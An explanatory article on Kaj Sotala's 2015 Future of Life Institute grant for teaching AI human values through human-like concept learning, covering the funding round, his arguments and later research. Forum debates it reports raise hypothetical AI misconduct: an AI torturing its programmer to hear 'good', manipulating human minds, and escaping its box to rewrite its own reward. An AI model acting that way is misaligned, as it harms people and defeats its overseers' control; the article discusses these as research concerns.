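# Kaj Sotala's $20,000 Future of Life Institute grant on value learning through human-like concepts

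## The award and the project it was meant to fund

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) recommended a $20,000 grant for Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher, to study whether AI systems could learn human values by forming concepts the way people do. He was to receive the money through Theiss Research, a small scientific non-profit in California. The main public record of the grant, FLI's *Teaching AI Systems Human Values Through Human-Like Concept Learning* (2023), contains only the project's title, the amount and two short descriptions of the work.

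FLI is a non-profit, founded in 2014, that supports research and campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, especially AI. Sotala had studied cognitive science at the University of Helsinki and finished a master's degree in computer science there in the year of the award. *Academic Papers*, the publication list on his website, includes conference talks and papers on AI risk going back to 2009. He was also close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI. MIRI called him a research associate in a 2016 notice, *New paper*. Sotala has since left research and now works as an emotion coach and writer.

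The project belongs to a field called value learning: building an AI system that first learns what people value and then acts on it, instead of being given a fixed goal. The appeal is easy to see, since nobody knows how to write down everything that people care about, and a fixed goal will leave something out. Daniel Dewey, who later helped FLI to run the 2015 competition, had proposed a formal version in 2011, and Sotala (2015), in *Desiderata for a model of human values*, took it as a starting point. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a score. Dewey's agent has a whole pool of such functions, each with some probability of being the right one, and it picks the action *a* with the highest weighted average:

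V(a) = P(U₁) × E[U₁ | a] + P(U₂) × E[U₂ | a] + …

Here P(U₁) is the probability that the function U₁ is correct, and E[U₁ | a] is the expected score of action a if it is. Suppose a household robot assigns an 80% probability to its owner wanting some old papers thrown out and 20% to the owner wanting them kept. Throwing them out scores 1 if the owner wants them gone and −10 if the owner wants them kept, while leaving them alone scores 0 either way. The expected score for throwing them out is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2, so the robot leaves them alone.

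Sotala thought this reasonable but very general. It gives neither the designers nor the machine a way to tell whether a candidate utility function correctly describes what somebody values. His project started at a more basic level, with the concepts people use to think about values.

### The 2015 round

The money came mostly from Elon Musk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Musk pledged $10 million after leading AI researchers signed an open letter calling for work on keeping AI robust and beneficial. FLI set aside about $6 million of it for a first competition and kept the remaining $4 million for later.

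Open Philanthropy, then closely tied to the charity evaluator GiveWell, joined as a second funder halfway through and added $1,186,000. It explains in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that its staff read the first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would leave promising ones without money. Musk had also required FLI to spread his gift evenly over three years, at $2 million a year. Since most applicants wanted level funding, any one-year or two-year project would have left some of the later money unused. The extra money made shorter projects easier to fund.

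The competition opened on 22 January, according to Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015). Applicants had until 1 March to submit a short first proposal, consisting of a 300-to-500-word summary, a rough budget and a CV (Future of Life Institute, *Grants RFP Overview*, 2015). A panel screened these and invited some applicants to submit a full proposal by 17 May, with a detailed budget and up to 15 pages on the research. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals confidentially. The panel then met in late June to choose the winners, and it could adjust budgets. On 1 July the institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced 37 winners out of almost 300 proposals in *And the winners are…* (2015). Payment was due on 1 September.

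The grants came from a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation rather than directly from FLI. The foundation makes grants from such a fund on the advice of whoever set it up, which is why FLI's pages give an "amount recommended". No other figure for Sotala's grant has turned up, nor has any record of the actual payment.

Sources give different totals for the whole round. Tegmark's announcement gave about $7 million, FLI's annual report for the year gives $7.1 million, and Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the current page for the round, gives $6.5 million. The 37 recommended amounts in the annual report add up to $6,704,830. The $7.1 million is close to Musk's $6 million plus Open Philanthropy's contribution, so it may be the amount available rather than the amount awarded, but this is a guess. Sotala's $20,000 is about 0.3% of any of these totals.

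### Why the money went through Theiss Research

Independent researchers could enter the competition but could not receive the money directly. According to Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), anyone could submit an initial proposal, whatever their credentials or affiliation. A full proposal required a host institution, because the fund would pay the institution, which would then pay the researcher. Institutions other than US universities also had to show that they were tax-exempt. Invitations to submit full proposals were due to go out around 21 March, so an applicant without a host by then had about eight weeks to find one.

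Two further rules made a specialised host attractive. FLI capped overhead, the share of a grant that an institution keeps for its own administration, at 15%. US law also restricts which foreign organisations an American charity can fund, so a university in Helsinki, for example, would have had to prove that it was equivalent to a US non-profit. FLI offered applicants who had trouble with either rule the names of organisations that could administer a grant for them. There is no record of whether it suggested Theiss to Sotala, or of why he did not go through MIRI, which hosted two other winners.

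Theiss Research was founded in 2006 and has its office in La Jolla, near San Diego, according to the non-profit database Cause IQ. Charity Navigator's *Theiss Research* page lists its mission as providing "a supportive environment" in which scientists can do research for public benefit. Most of its scientists work in fields far from AI. In the 2022 tax filing excerpted by Intellispect, sixteen of the research staff were in materials science and eight in physics, and government grants made up about $2.3 million of the $2.5 million in revenue. Revenue was already close to that level when Sotala's grant arrived. Tax data on ProPublica's *Theiss Research* page show $2.4 million for 2015, 96% of it from contributions and grants. His $20,000 would have been less than 1% of that year's revenue.

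Another winner in the same round, Long Ouyang, also used this route, with a recommended award of $99,750 through Theiss for a project on software that writes programs from a user's examples. Theiss seems to have been an administrative home for both winners. There is no sign that it had an AI group for them to join, although *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, the 2016 paper that came out of the grant period, lists Theiss alongside MIRI as Sotala's affiliation.

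Theiss's fee on this grant is unknown. If the fee was within FLI's cap, it was at most about $3,000, which left Sotala with $17,000 or more.

### The smallest grant of the round

*Making a Difference*, the Future of Life Institute's annual report for 2015, lists every award, and none is smaller than Sotala's. In the forum thread *Anyone know more about this proposal from IDSIA?*, a commenter who can only be Sotala linked to the list of winners and said that his grant was the smallest on it, but that he was "definitely not complaining".

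| Principal investigator | Project | Recommended amount |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, UC Berkeley | Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning | $342,727 |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | Inferring Human Values | $227,212 |
| Paul Christiano, UC Berkeley | Counterfactual Human Oversight | $50,000 |
| Katja Grace, MIRI | AI Impacts | $49,310 |
| Ramana Kumar, Cambridge | Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning | $36,750 |
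| Bart Selman, Cornell | Scaling-up AI Systems | $24,950 |
| Kaj Sotala, Theiss Research | Teaching AI Systems Human Values | $20,000 |

FLI had told applicants to expect project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000. Dividing $6.5 million by 37 gives a mean award of about $176,000, but a single $1.5 million grant for a policy centre at Oxford raises that figure. The median among the 32 ordinary project grants was about $130,000. Ten of the 32 were below $100,000, but it was uncommon for a grant to be as small as Sotala's $20,000, a fifth of the lower end of the advertised range.

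FLI was partly responsible for this. The applicants had asked for a total of $105 million, around $350,000 each, and FLI told the finalists that reviewers would have an incentive to approve many small projects instead of a few large ones. Open Philanthropy quotes the email, in which FLI predicted a much higher success rate at $250,000 than at $500,000 and another significant rise at $100,000. This gave finalists good reason to ask for less. Sotala's budget is not public, so it is unclear whether he asked for $20,000 or the panel reduced his request to that amount.

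The grant to AI Impacts, a project that forecasts the course of AI, gives some idea of how far Sotala's $20,000 could go. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, expected the project's $49,310, together with $8,700 from another funder, to pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. At $49,310 a year, $20,000 would last just under five months. Costs in Finland may have been lower, and Sotala may have needed no salary for part of the time, but his grant was clearly meant to cover a few months of one person's work.

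The Evans grant is closer in subject to Sotala's and more than eleven times the size. Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values* describes a plan to infer what people want from their choices, while allowing for procrastination, impulsiveness and bad planning. Evans's team would write algorithms, run them on real-world data and compare the results with people's own judgments of their preferences. Sotala proposed to approach the same problem through psychology, and also to run experiments. That August, Open Philanthropy named the projects of Russell, Evans and Christiano as examples of the round's value-learning work.

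### How Sotala chose the proposal, and what it promised

Sotala nearly did not apply. When another user urged him to in an online discussion of the call, he answered that he had too many ideas to choose from. One was a research programme on concept learning, which he had set out in a paper before the award, without FLI funding. Another was to work out what human values and preferences are by reading work in neuroscience, emotion research, economics, philosophy and anthropology with an AI designer's needs in mind.

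He also had an idea about what researchers call ontology identification. Suppose an AI's goals refer to things in its model of the world, and the AI then discovers that the model is wrong, much as physicists discovered that classical mechanics was. What do the goals refer to now? Sotala's suggestion was to look for the patterns of inference in the old model that still hold in the new one and to carry the valued things across along those lines. (This problem did get some FLI money in the end: the abstract of MIRI's own project, on the Future of Life Institute's page for the round, mentions it as something the team hoped to start formalising.)

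FLI let each person submit several initial proposals but only one full proposal, so Sotala considered submitting all three and letting FLI choose. The other user told him to submit the concept-learning one at once, since it was practically written, and doubted that "what are human values?" would attract much money from FLI, which seemed to prefer projects closer to code. The user admitted that this was an outsider's guess. Still, the winning proposal included machine-learning experiments, while the 2016 paper is an attempt to say what human values are.

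Sotala was comfortable with what he called "vague philosophizing", the level at which he placed his earlier concept-learning paper, but much less sure that he could do rigorous technical work. He was also getting encouraging feedback on other things, mainly rationality training and community-building, and wondered whether he should be doing those instead. He decided to apply because the first stage didn't commit him to anything. FLI invited a full proposal, and he wrote one.

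The full proposal is not public. FLI published only a lay summary and a technical abstract, which its rules limited to 200 words each. Both start from the premise that an AI system must understand human values to respect them, and that it needs concepts similar to ours to understand them. The project's three pieces of work follow from this premise.

1. A review of the literature in the relevant fields, which neither text names.
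2. Experiments with deep learning, that is, machine learning with many-layered neural networks that build their own internal representations of data. In a network trained on photographs, the lower layers typically come to respond to edges and textures and the higher ones to whole objects. Human concepts seem to form a hierarchy too, and on the strength of that likeness Sotala would try existing deep-learning methods on "moral concepts", the concepts through which moral values are defined.
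3. A study of how far reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward signal, affects the development of human concepts and values. The lay summary speaks only of "a particular hypothesis" about where our concepts and values come from, presumably the same one.

The experiments are the most ambitious part of the plan and also the vaguest. Both texts use the verb "attempt", and neither specifies which moral concepts Sotala would use, what data a network would learn them from, or what result would count as success. The full proposal may well have been more specific, since FLI had told applicants that strong proposals would state what they would produce and when. The experiments also relied most on the technical skill Sotala had doubted. According to Open Philanthropy, deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners of that round.

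## Why an AI might learn the concepts that people have

Before he won the grant, Sotala set out the reasoning behind the proposal in a paper and a series of four blog posts. The paper, "Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI", was for a workshop on AI and ethics at AAAI-15, a large AI conference. He announced it online in *My new paper: Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI*. The posts appeared on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who worry about AI risk. The series began on 14 April 2015 with *Concept Safety* (2015), and he later gathered the posts under the same title, *Concept Safety* (2019).

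Sotala began this work months before FLI chose its winners, and the grant did not pay for it. But the first post came out while finalists were preparing their full proposals, so the series may be close to what Sotala told FLI's reviewers.

### From fuzzy concepts to shared ones

An autonomous AI may have to respect things like well-being or rights. Nobody can give it necessary and sufficient conditions for well-being, which are conditions that every case of well-being meets and nothing else does. One reader of Sotala's announcement was confused by the paper's call for an accurate specification of something that has no definition. Sotala answered that specifying a concept can also mean building a system that learns the concept itself. Another reader compared this to teaching somebody about the moon by pointing at it instead of describing it.

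Pointing works between people because they generalise in similar ways. An AI might generalise differently, a worry Sotala took from a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. They imagined telling an AI to stay inside a lead box. "This lead box here" is hard to define rigorously, so they considered teaching the rule through feedback on good and bad behaviour. But people have a common genetic design, and the human idea of sharing, for instance, comes partly from an inherited tendency to return favours. A machine given the same lessons as a human child could learn a different rule.

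Sotala suggested that human concept learning may have a fairly simple basis. The workshop paper reviews evidence that the brain forms concepts with a limited set of rules and mechanisms. If it does, engineers could build a system with similar mechanisms that could learn similar concepts. In the April post, he considered whether the mechanism might hardly matter. There may be one best way to organise a given kind of data for a given task, and any good learner would tend to find it.

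His evidence came from word embeddings, in which a neural network represents each word as a point in a space with many dimensions. Suppose a network is trained only to tell valid sentences from invalid ones. To accept "the king sat on his throne" and reject "the king sat on her throne", it has to keep track of gender. The step from "man" to "woman" is then roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", although the network wasn't trained to make them match. Other researchers trained a system to place photographs in a space of words, using only eight kinds of object. When they gave it pictures of cats, which were not in its training data, it placed them near the word "cat".

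Sotala himself objected that these networks picked up human categories because they learned from human sentences, and that an AI that learned about the world on its own might not. He called the results only "mildly suggestive". The objection is weaker for today's large language models, which learn mostly from what people have written.

### Comparing the concepts of two minds

Judging whether two minds have similar concepts requires an account of what a concept is. Sotala borrowed one from the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who treats a concept as a region in a conceptual space. Colour is the usual example. Its space has three dimensions: hue, which is circular; saturation, from grey to full intensity; and brightness, from black to white. Colours that are almost black or almost white can vary little in saturation, so the space narrows towards both ends like a spindle. "Blue" is a region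 inside it. The space describes how people experience colour rather than the physics of light. Wavelengths lie along a line, but people see hues as a circle.

Nothing can have a hue without also having a brightness, so the colour dimensions belong together in what Gärdenfors calls a domain. More complicated concepts combine several domains. He thinks much of the work of learning is finding new dimensions, and that dividing up the space afterwards is comparatively easy. Small children, for example, confuse the volume of a drink with its height in the glass until about the age of five.

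None of this shows that different people have similar spaces, so Sotala turned to a 2011 brain-imaging study by Shinkareva and colleagues. They showed participants the names of tools and dwellings and, separately, line drawings of the same things. They trained a machine-learning classifier to distinguish tools from dwellings using the brain activity that the drawings evoked, and it could then do the same using the activity that the words evoked. Training on the words and testing on the drawings also worked. The researchers then trained the classifier on the word data of all participants but one, and had it classify the remaining person's responses to the drawings. It did reliably better than chance for 8 of the 12 participants.

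With a 5% threshold for each person, the expected number of successes by luck alone would be less than one in twelve, so some part of the patterns carries over from one brain to another. But the classifier only had to separate tools from dwellings, and it still failed for a third of the participants. Concrete objects like these are also much easier cases than an abstract concept like fairness.

Sotala proposed to use the same method on machines. Researchers could record a person's brain activity and an AI's internal activity for the same concepts, then look for a translation between the two, much as others had already done with English and Chinese word embeddings. If the translation mapped the brain pattern for "cat" to the AI's representation of "cat", the two systems would have similar concepts, at least in that area.

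He also suggested training for the similarity directly. The AI would learn its ordinary task under an extra constraint: a classifier built on human brain data must also be able to pick out the right concepts in the AI's internal representations. He gave no formula, but in the usual notation of machine learning the AI would minimise something like

total error = task error + λ × (error of the brain-trained classifier on the AI's representations)

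where λ sets how much the resemblance counts. Set it too low and the constraint does nothing; set it too high and the AI may get worse at its task. Brain scans and network activations also come in different formats, so the translation would have to exist already. The idea is still on research agendas. RealKM (2026), a magazine on knowledge management, lists fine-tuning AI systems on brain data, so as to align the representational spaces of humans and machines, among the ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer.

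### Do good learners converge?

The longest argument under the April post was with Jacob Cannell, a programmer who was working on software for simulating neural networks. Cannell thought Sotala had been too cautious. He argued that for any fixed goal, data and computing limits, there is only one best solution, though it may have many equivalent encodings. Real learners never reach that solution, he said, but the closer they get to it, the less they can differ from one another.

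Sotala replied that the argument needs two further assumptions before it says anything about people and machines:

1. The same organisation of data is best for biological cells and for a digital computer.
2. Evolution has brought the human brain close to that best organisation.

Sotala doubted that cells and computers would favour exactly the same organisation, but thought designers could get round this by not insisting on the most efficient digital design. He thought the brain was closer to the optimum in some subjects than in others. People combine sight and touch almost as well as the best statistical method would. Abstract mathematics is so recent in evolutionary terms that he expected the brain to represent it badly.

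As evidence of convergence, Cannell noted that the first visual area of the brain and the first layer of most machine-vision systems learn very similar filters from natural images. Cannell also held that the cortex uses one general method to learn everything from vision to physics. Sotala accepted much of this, but thought that people's special ability to understand other people, which autism can impair, suggested that evolution had tuned some kinds of learning in advance. Cannell thought that learning alone could produce such a specialised ability.

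The weak point is probably that the best solution depends on the goal, and nobody knows exactly what goals shaped human learning, as another commenter mentioned in passing. Filters for simple visual patterns are useful to almost anything that sees, but a system with no body to protect and no need for allies might have no use for the difference between loyalty and betrayal. It would need that difference constantly if its task were to predict what people write.

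### Bodies, alien concepts and the sailor's island

The workshop paper lists several difficulties: human thought depends on having a human body and contains odd remnants of evolution, and concepts are partly social. Sotala's draft abstract called these "possible complications". The revised abstract called them "major challenges", after a reader pointed out that the paper treats them as core problems.

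He responded to the concern about embodiment by proposing to make the machine more like a person. He imagined a kind of childhood in which programmers would gradually raise an AI's intelligence while telling it what was good or bad, possibly giving it a humanoid body at first. He acknowledged that a sudden jump in AI progress might leave no time for a childhood, and that the AI would pick up the values of its particular programmers.

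Even if an AI's concepts matched people's, the match might not last, because a more intelligent AI could develop concepts that people do not have. Sotala compared this to living on a flat surface where a rectangle marks a forbidden area, then discovering height and having to decide whether the walls go up for ever or can be climbed over. American law faced a similar question when aeroplanes arrived. Landowners had traditionally owned everything above their land without limit, and the law changed so that they could not forbid flights. Sotala thought an AI should settle such questions the same way, by asking what its old values imply about the new situation. In the same way, a physicist who learns that location is not well defined in quantum mechanics still avoids stepping out of a sixth-floor window.

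A commenter called orthonormal was much more pessimistic, arguing that a superhuman AI would gain an enormous number of new dimensions. Its search for the best action could then easily end on a strange case that its training had never covered, such as a way of manipulating human minds that human minds cannot grasp. Sotala answered, with low confidence, that if our present values really leave a question open, many answers to it are equally good. That is reasonable where people would be indifferent, but it doesn't help if they would object strongly and the AI's version of their values has missed the objection.

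Years later, Sotala stressed a different problem, that concepts depend on the task. Two people in the same environment will form very different concepts if they have different jobs, or even different tools. His best example is traditional Polynesian navigation. To sail from one island to another, the navigator pictures a third island and follows its position against the stars. The third island is sometimes imaginary, though some anthropologists took it for an emergency refuge. The navigators had extreme difficulty understanding maps drawn from above.

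The original plan was to get the concepts right and then express values in them. This becomes harder if people form the concepts that help them get what they want, because a designer must then already know a good deal about human values to predict which concepts people will find natural.

The researcher whom Sotala was answering thought that the world contains a discrete set of concepts, and that a creature's values only determine which of them it uses. An alien with no interest in the Earth's surface would have no concept of a tree, but no creature would have a concept that is almost "tree" and not quite. Someone else objected that concepts should shift gradually with a learner's aims and senses, and was told that such shifts would be slight. That seems right for trees, but fairness is a harder case, since people who agree on all the facts of a situation can still disagree about whether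 it was fair.

### What later experiments found

In 2023 and 2024 a group around the psychologist Thomas Griffiths at Princeton took up the same premise. Rane, Bruna and colleagues argued in *Concept Alignment* (2024) that humans and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. They too used the example of a child who confuses height with volume, and added that such a child and an adult may not agree on a fair way to share the juice.

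Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the idea in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023). They wrote 50 short descriptions of morally relevant actions. People scored how moral each action was and rated how similar the actions were to one another, and about 20 language models also rated the similarities. A simple learning agent then used one model's ratings as its fixed representation of the actions. In each of up to 1,000 rounds, it chose an action and received a noisy version of the human moral score as its reward. It trained on 25 actions and was then tested on the other 25 without further learning.

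The similarity ratings matter because the agent uses them to guess the score of an action it has not tried. In the mathematical model behind the experiment, the guess is

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y holds the scores it already knows, K the similarities among the known actions, and K* the similarities between known and new ones. With two known actions this reduces, under simplifying assumptions, to c(y₁ + y₂)/(1 + d), where d is the similarity between the known actions and c is the similarity of the new action to each of them. Say the agent has scored −1 for stealing sweets and −1 for stealing a book, with d = 0.6, and is now considering somebody's wallet. If it sees the likeness as a person would, with c = 0.8, it predicts −1. With c = 0.2 it predicts only −0.25, and is much likelier to take the wallet and find out.

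The results fitted the model. Agents with more human-like similarity ratings earned more reward and took fewer immoral actions, both during practice and on the new actions. The pattern held for other values such as honesty and fairness, but when the agents had to learn how difficult an action was, human-like ratings gave no significant advantage on new actions. In a control test where the reward was the number of characters in the action's description, the human ratings were not the best ones to have, so the benefit was specific to human judgments. All 50 actions came from a single category, justice, and all the raters were English-speaking internet users in the US.

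A common test of whether AI systems actually have human-like representations uses sets of three pictures. A person picks the odd one out, which reveals which two they see as most alike, and the model's choices are compared with theirs. People often disagree, so even a perfect model could match their choices only about 67% of the time, according to *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022). A random guess would be right a third of the time.

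Google DeepMind (2025) has since used such judgments to reshape a vision model. After the training, food, animals and furniture formed separate clusters in the model's map of objects, which previously had no visible organisation. Muttenthaler also led the paper on this approach, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024). Of these projects, this one is the closest to Sotala's proposal because human data directly shape the machine's representations, although the data are people's choices, not brain scans.

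Language models develop somewhat human-like concepts without any such push. Researchers collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments from them on 1,854 objects, and could describe the results with 66 interpretable dimensions, which is close to the sort of space Gärdenfors had in mind. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models infer concepts from dictionary-style descriptions, and found that the resulting representations predicted human judgments and matched patterns of brain activity. These results support Sotala's hope more than Cannell's theory, because language models learn from human writing, so their similarity to people does not show that an independent learner would reach the same concepts.

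It is unclear whether bigger models are more human-like. Studdiford and colleagues tested over 75 models in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that size made little difference. Training to follow instructions was among the best predictors of human-likeness. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, found that larger models were more human-like, but they compared only five models, ranked them by outside estimates of size, and treated the ranking as a rough measure of capability. The trend explained about 16% of the variation.

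Hong and colleagues had twenty people and the five models rate 766 words from spoken Mandarin stories on ten dimensions, such as space, time and emotion. They then tested how well each set of ratings explained the link between the storyteller's brain activity and that of 22 listeners. Both sets explained part of it. The more important result for moral concepts is that the models differed most from people on animacy, emotion and socialness. On animacy and emotion, the larger models' ratings were not significantly closer to human ones. None of the five is a current model, so the gaps may have narrowed since. But most moral concepts involve living things, feelings and other people, and a good average score over hammers, houses and animals could easily hide a weakness in these areas.

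*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for figurative language. Models agreed with people less than people agreed with one another, even after a more structured task improved the results for sarcasm and Gen Z slang.

### Knowing a value and acting on it

A commenter called Houshalter had no doubt that an AI could learn what people mean by "good", but thought it might still torture the programmer into saying "good" over and over. "The AI understands what you mean, it just doesn't care," Houshalter wrote. People are like this too. In the passage Sotala quoted, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom noted that most of us have worked out what we should do, whether or not we do it.

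The Princeton experiment cannot settle whether an AI that learns human values would also care about them, because Wynn and colleagues built their agent to seek reward and made the reward equal to the human moral score. They measured how quickly and safely such an agent learns a value, and they describe human-like representations as helpful but not sufficient.

Cannell suggested combining concept learning with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what people do and infers what they are trying to achieve. Paul Christiano, another winner in the 2015 round, doubted that this would identify anyone's values. He asked whether you could tell which outcomes were good even if you knew exactly what a person would do in every possible situation. The simplest accurate model of a person would describe many particular habits of thought and might not contain a neat list of values. Cannell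 thought the problem could be solved in principle, given enough data and computing power.

An AI that infers people's values from what they do also needs to consider their concepts. Suppose a woman always walks the long way round a park because she does not know that the gate in the middle opens. An observer who assumes that she knows will conclude that she likes the long walk. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) showed formally that ignoring a person's concepts can lead to systematic mistakes of this sort. They propose inferring concepts and values together, and their experiments suggest that people do something similar when they watch others. This method would help an AI understand the woman better, but would not by itself give it a reason to help her.

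Sotala replied to Houshalter that the AI's own goals should be grounded in the concepts it shares with people, and that it should come to care about the same things they do before anyone let it out of its box. He did not explain how a concept would turn into a goal. He admitted that the AI might escape first and rewrite its own reward, and he described the whole approach as "hacking at the edges".

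## The 2016 paper that defined human values as concepts charged with feeling

Sotala's posts had not explained how having a concept leads to caring about it. He tried to explain how people come to care in "Defining Human Values for Value Learners", which he presented at a workshop on AI, ethics and society at AAAI-16. He proposed that a human value is itself a kind of concept. It groups situations that have led to reward, and a person comes to feel good or bad about the concept as well as about the reward. He thought an AI that could map these concepts and feelings would understand people better than one that only recorded their choices.

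### What a utility function leaves out

Economists already have a formal concept close to that of a value, the utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built it from preferences. A person offered A or B either prefers one or is indifferent. If all the person's choices are consistent, a single set of scores can represent them.

People's choices are often inconsistent, but Sotala thought it was a far more serious problem that preferences in this sense don't explain why people choose what they do. Economists can predict what people will buy without knowing why, but an AI meant to serve someone also needs to know their reasons.

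For one thing, people are in conflict with themselves. A drug addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. In a test called "Less Is More", a child sees a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and gets the tray that he or she does not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. Taken literally, their choices show a preference for fewer treats. (Sotala presumes that the children were unhappy about the outcome, which the researchers did not report.)

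Choices also don't show what an experience feels like. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the pull towards a thing, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. The two depend on different processes in the brain, and an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other.

Finally, a list of preferences doesn't explain how values change or how they apply to something new. Sotala returned to the example of the American landowners and the aeroplanes, and suggested that the law changed because landowners lost little and everybody gained a new way to travel. An AI that knew only that landowners preferred to own all the air above them could not have worked this out.

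alice0meta, a reader of Sotala's draft criteria for a theory of values, complained without elaborating that he was attacking a straw man. The complaint has some merit, because a utility function can mathematically give scores to experiences or changes of mind. But it would only summarise what the person would choose, and would not help predict choices that nobody has seen yet. Sotala made this point in an interview with Creighton (2019), *How Can AI Systems Understand Human Values?*, saying that utility functions "describe behavior rather than the causes of behavior". The approach he criticised still dominates the field's theory and practice, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024).

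### From reward to a concept

Sotala turned to reinforcement learning because it is a general theory of how an agent can learn to act in an uncertain world. The theory separates reward from value. Reward is the immediate signal that the agent learns to maximise. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ the reward for the one after that, and so on. E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The result depends on how the agent will behave, since being near food is worth little to an agent that walks away from it.

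Suppose s₁ is sitting in front of a hot meal. States s₂ to s₅, each one step from s₁, are standing in your own kitchen, in a canteen queue, in the doorway of a restaurant and in a friend's hall. Acting in s₁ gives a reward of 10, nothing else gives any reward, and γ is 0.9. Then s₁ has a value of 10, s₂ to s₅ each have a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and a state two steps away has a value of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

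These four places look nothing alike, but a learner benefits from treating them as one kind of thing. If the reward for a meal rises to 20, a learner with four separate entries has to correct each of them from 9 to 18. A learner with a single concept, something like "about to be fed", makes the correction once and can apply the new estimate to a fifth such place. Sotala expected successful organisms to form concepts in this way. He also expected the concept covering s₂ to s₅ to lie closer to s₁ in conceptual space than to states many steps away.

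The concept now has its own value, so someone who recognises "about to be fed" gets the 9 immediately, without thinking of the meal. Sotala thought people come to value such concepts for their own sake, as someone who first liked visiting friends for the food might end up caring about hospitality.

The paper's boldest claim is that some concepts keep their appeal after the reward stops. In ordinary reinforcement learning, that appeal would fade. If a learner valued a place at 9 for its meals, the meals stopped for good, and the learner corrected a tenth of its error on each visit, the value would fall to about 3 after ten visits. Sotala distinguishes instrumental values, which lose their appeal when the reward goes, from intrinsic ones, which keep it, but he gives no rule for which concepts end up in which group. Other people may influence which values last. Rigoli's *Cultural Incentive Learning*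 (2025) proposes that learning from reward changes people's values when their society changes, while imitating others helps preserve the old ones.

As evidence that learners group states by value, Sotala cited a DeepMind AI agent that had learned 49 Atari video games, using the same design and settings for each, and played at a level comparable to that of a professional games tester. In its internal representation of *Space Invaders*, screens with similar values lay close together even when they looked quite different, while screens that looked alike but differed in value lay further apart. However, DeepMind had trained the agent to estimate future reward, so some sorting by value is to be expected. People also learn by watching, talking and predicting what will happen next, which may do a lot to shape their concepts.

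### Where the rewards come from

If values grow out of rewards, what decides which things are rewarding? Evolution favours whatever raises fitness, which is roughly success in leaving surviving offspring and helping relatives to do so. But no animal can observe its own lifetime fitness and learn from it. Satinder Singh and colleagues therefore asked which reward signal would serve an animal best. Take an agent and let it live in an environment e with a reward function r. Its life produces a history h, and a fitness function F gives that history a score. The optimal reward function is

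r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where the average runs over the environments the agent might be born into. Put simply, r* is the set of likes and dislikes that makes its owner fittest on average, and it need not refer to fitness at all.

In one of Singh's simulations, agents could practise simple skills during the first half of their lives but could raise their fitness only in the second half. The best reward function still rewarded the young agents for practising. As adults they raised their fitness sooner than agents that had to learn everything from scratch. Sotala took this as an explanation of why people enjoy play and exploration without any further reward.

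Sotala thought emotions served a similar purpose. Many psychologists hold that an emotion follows from a judgment about one's situation. Losing a first love and losing a treasured possession have no physical features in common, but both cause sadness because something valued has gone for good. An emotion can therefore indicate which situations belong together, and he suggested that evolution made the emotions that go with desirable situations rewarding. In a toy simulation by Robert Marinier and John Laird, an agent with simple emotions learned faster than a standard agent because it got feedback before it reached its goal.

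### Feeling as a record of value

Sotala proposed that the brain stores at least part of its estimates of value as affect, the pleasantness or unpleasantness that people feel when they think of something. He defined a human value as a concept that abstracts over situations in which a person has received rewards, and that has taken on a positive or negative feeling that shifts with context.

Some of his evidence comes from surveys. The feelings that high-school students attached to images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours, and adults' feelings about nuclear power predicted whether they supported it. These findings are correlations, and the students may have felt better about some behaviours because they already engaged in them.

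The animal evidence is stronger. Rats normally dislike very salty tastes, but rats that lack salt want them even before tasting one in that state. They seem to recalculate the value from their bodily state, which they couldn't do if it were a simple running average of past rewards. Feelings also spread backwards, as value does from s₁ to s₂. Someone who avoids the zoo for fear of snakes may become anxious about situations where a friend might suggest going there, and later about whatever leads to those situations. Carruthers defends a related view in *On Valence*, that pleasantness and unpleasantness represent how good or bad things are for an organism.

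Sotala's choice of "liking" over "wanting" is harder to defend. He thought the things people like seemed closer to what they truly value, while wanting without liking seemed closer to a compulsion. He called this a preliminary conjecture. But the value function in his theory is meant to guide behaviour, which sounds more like wanting. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the opposite choice in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023). He uses "valence" for a brain signal that keeps a thought going or discards it, and considers it closer to wanting. For example, the thought of going upstairs for a sweater appeals to someone who is cold, even though the trip is not much fun.

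It may be a mistake to choose between liking and wanting. In *Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning*, Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots add "approving" and propose measuring all three separately: liking from facial expressions, wanting from behaviour, and approving by asking people for a numerical rating. An addict who wants a drug but no longer enjoys it and disapproves of taking it would then have a separate score for each, and a designer would at least see the conflict.

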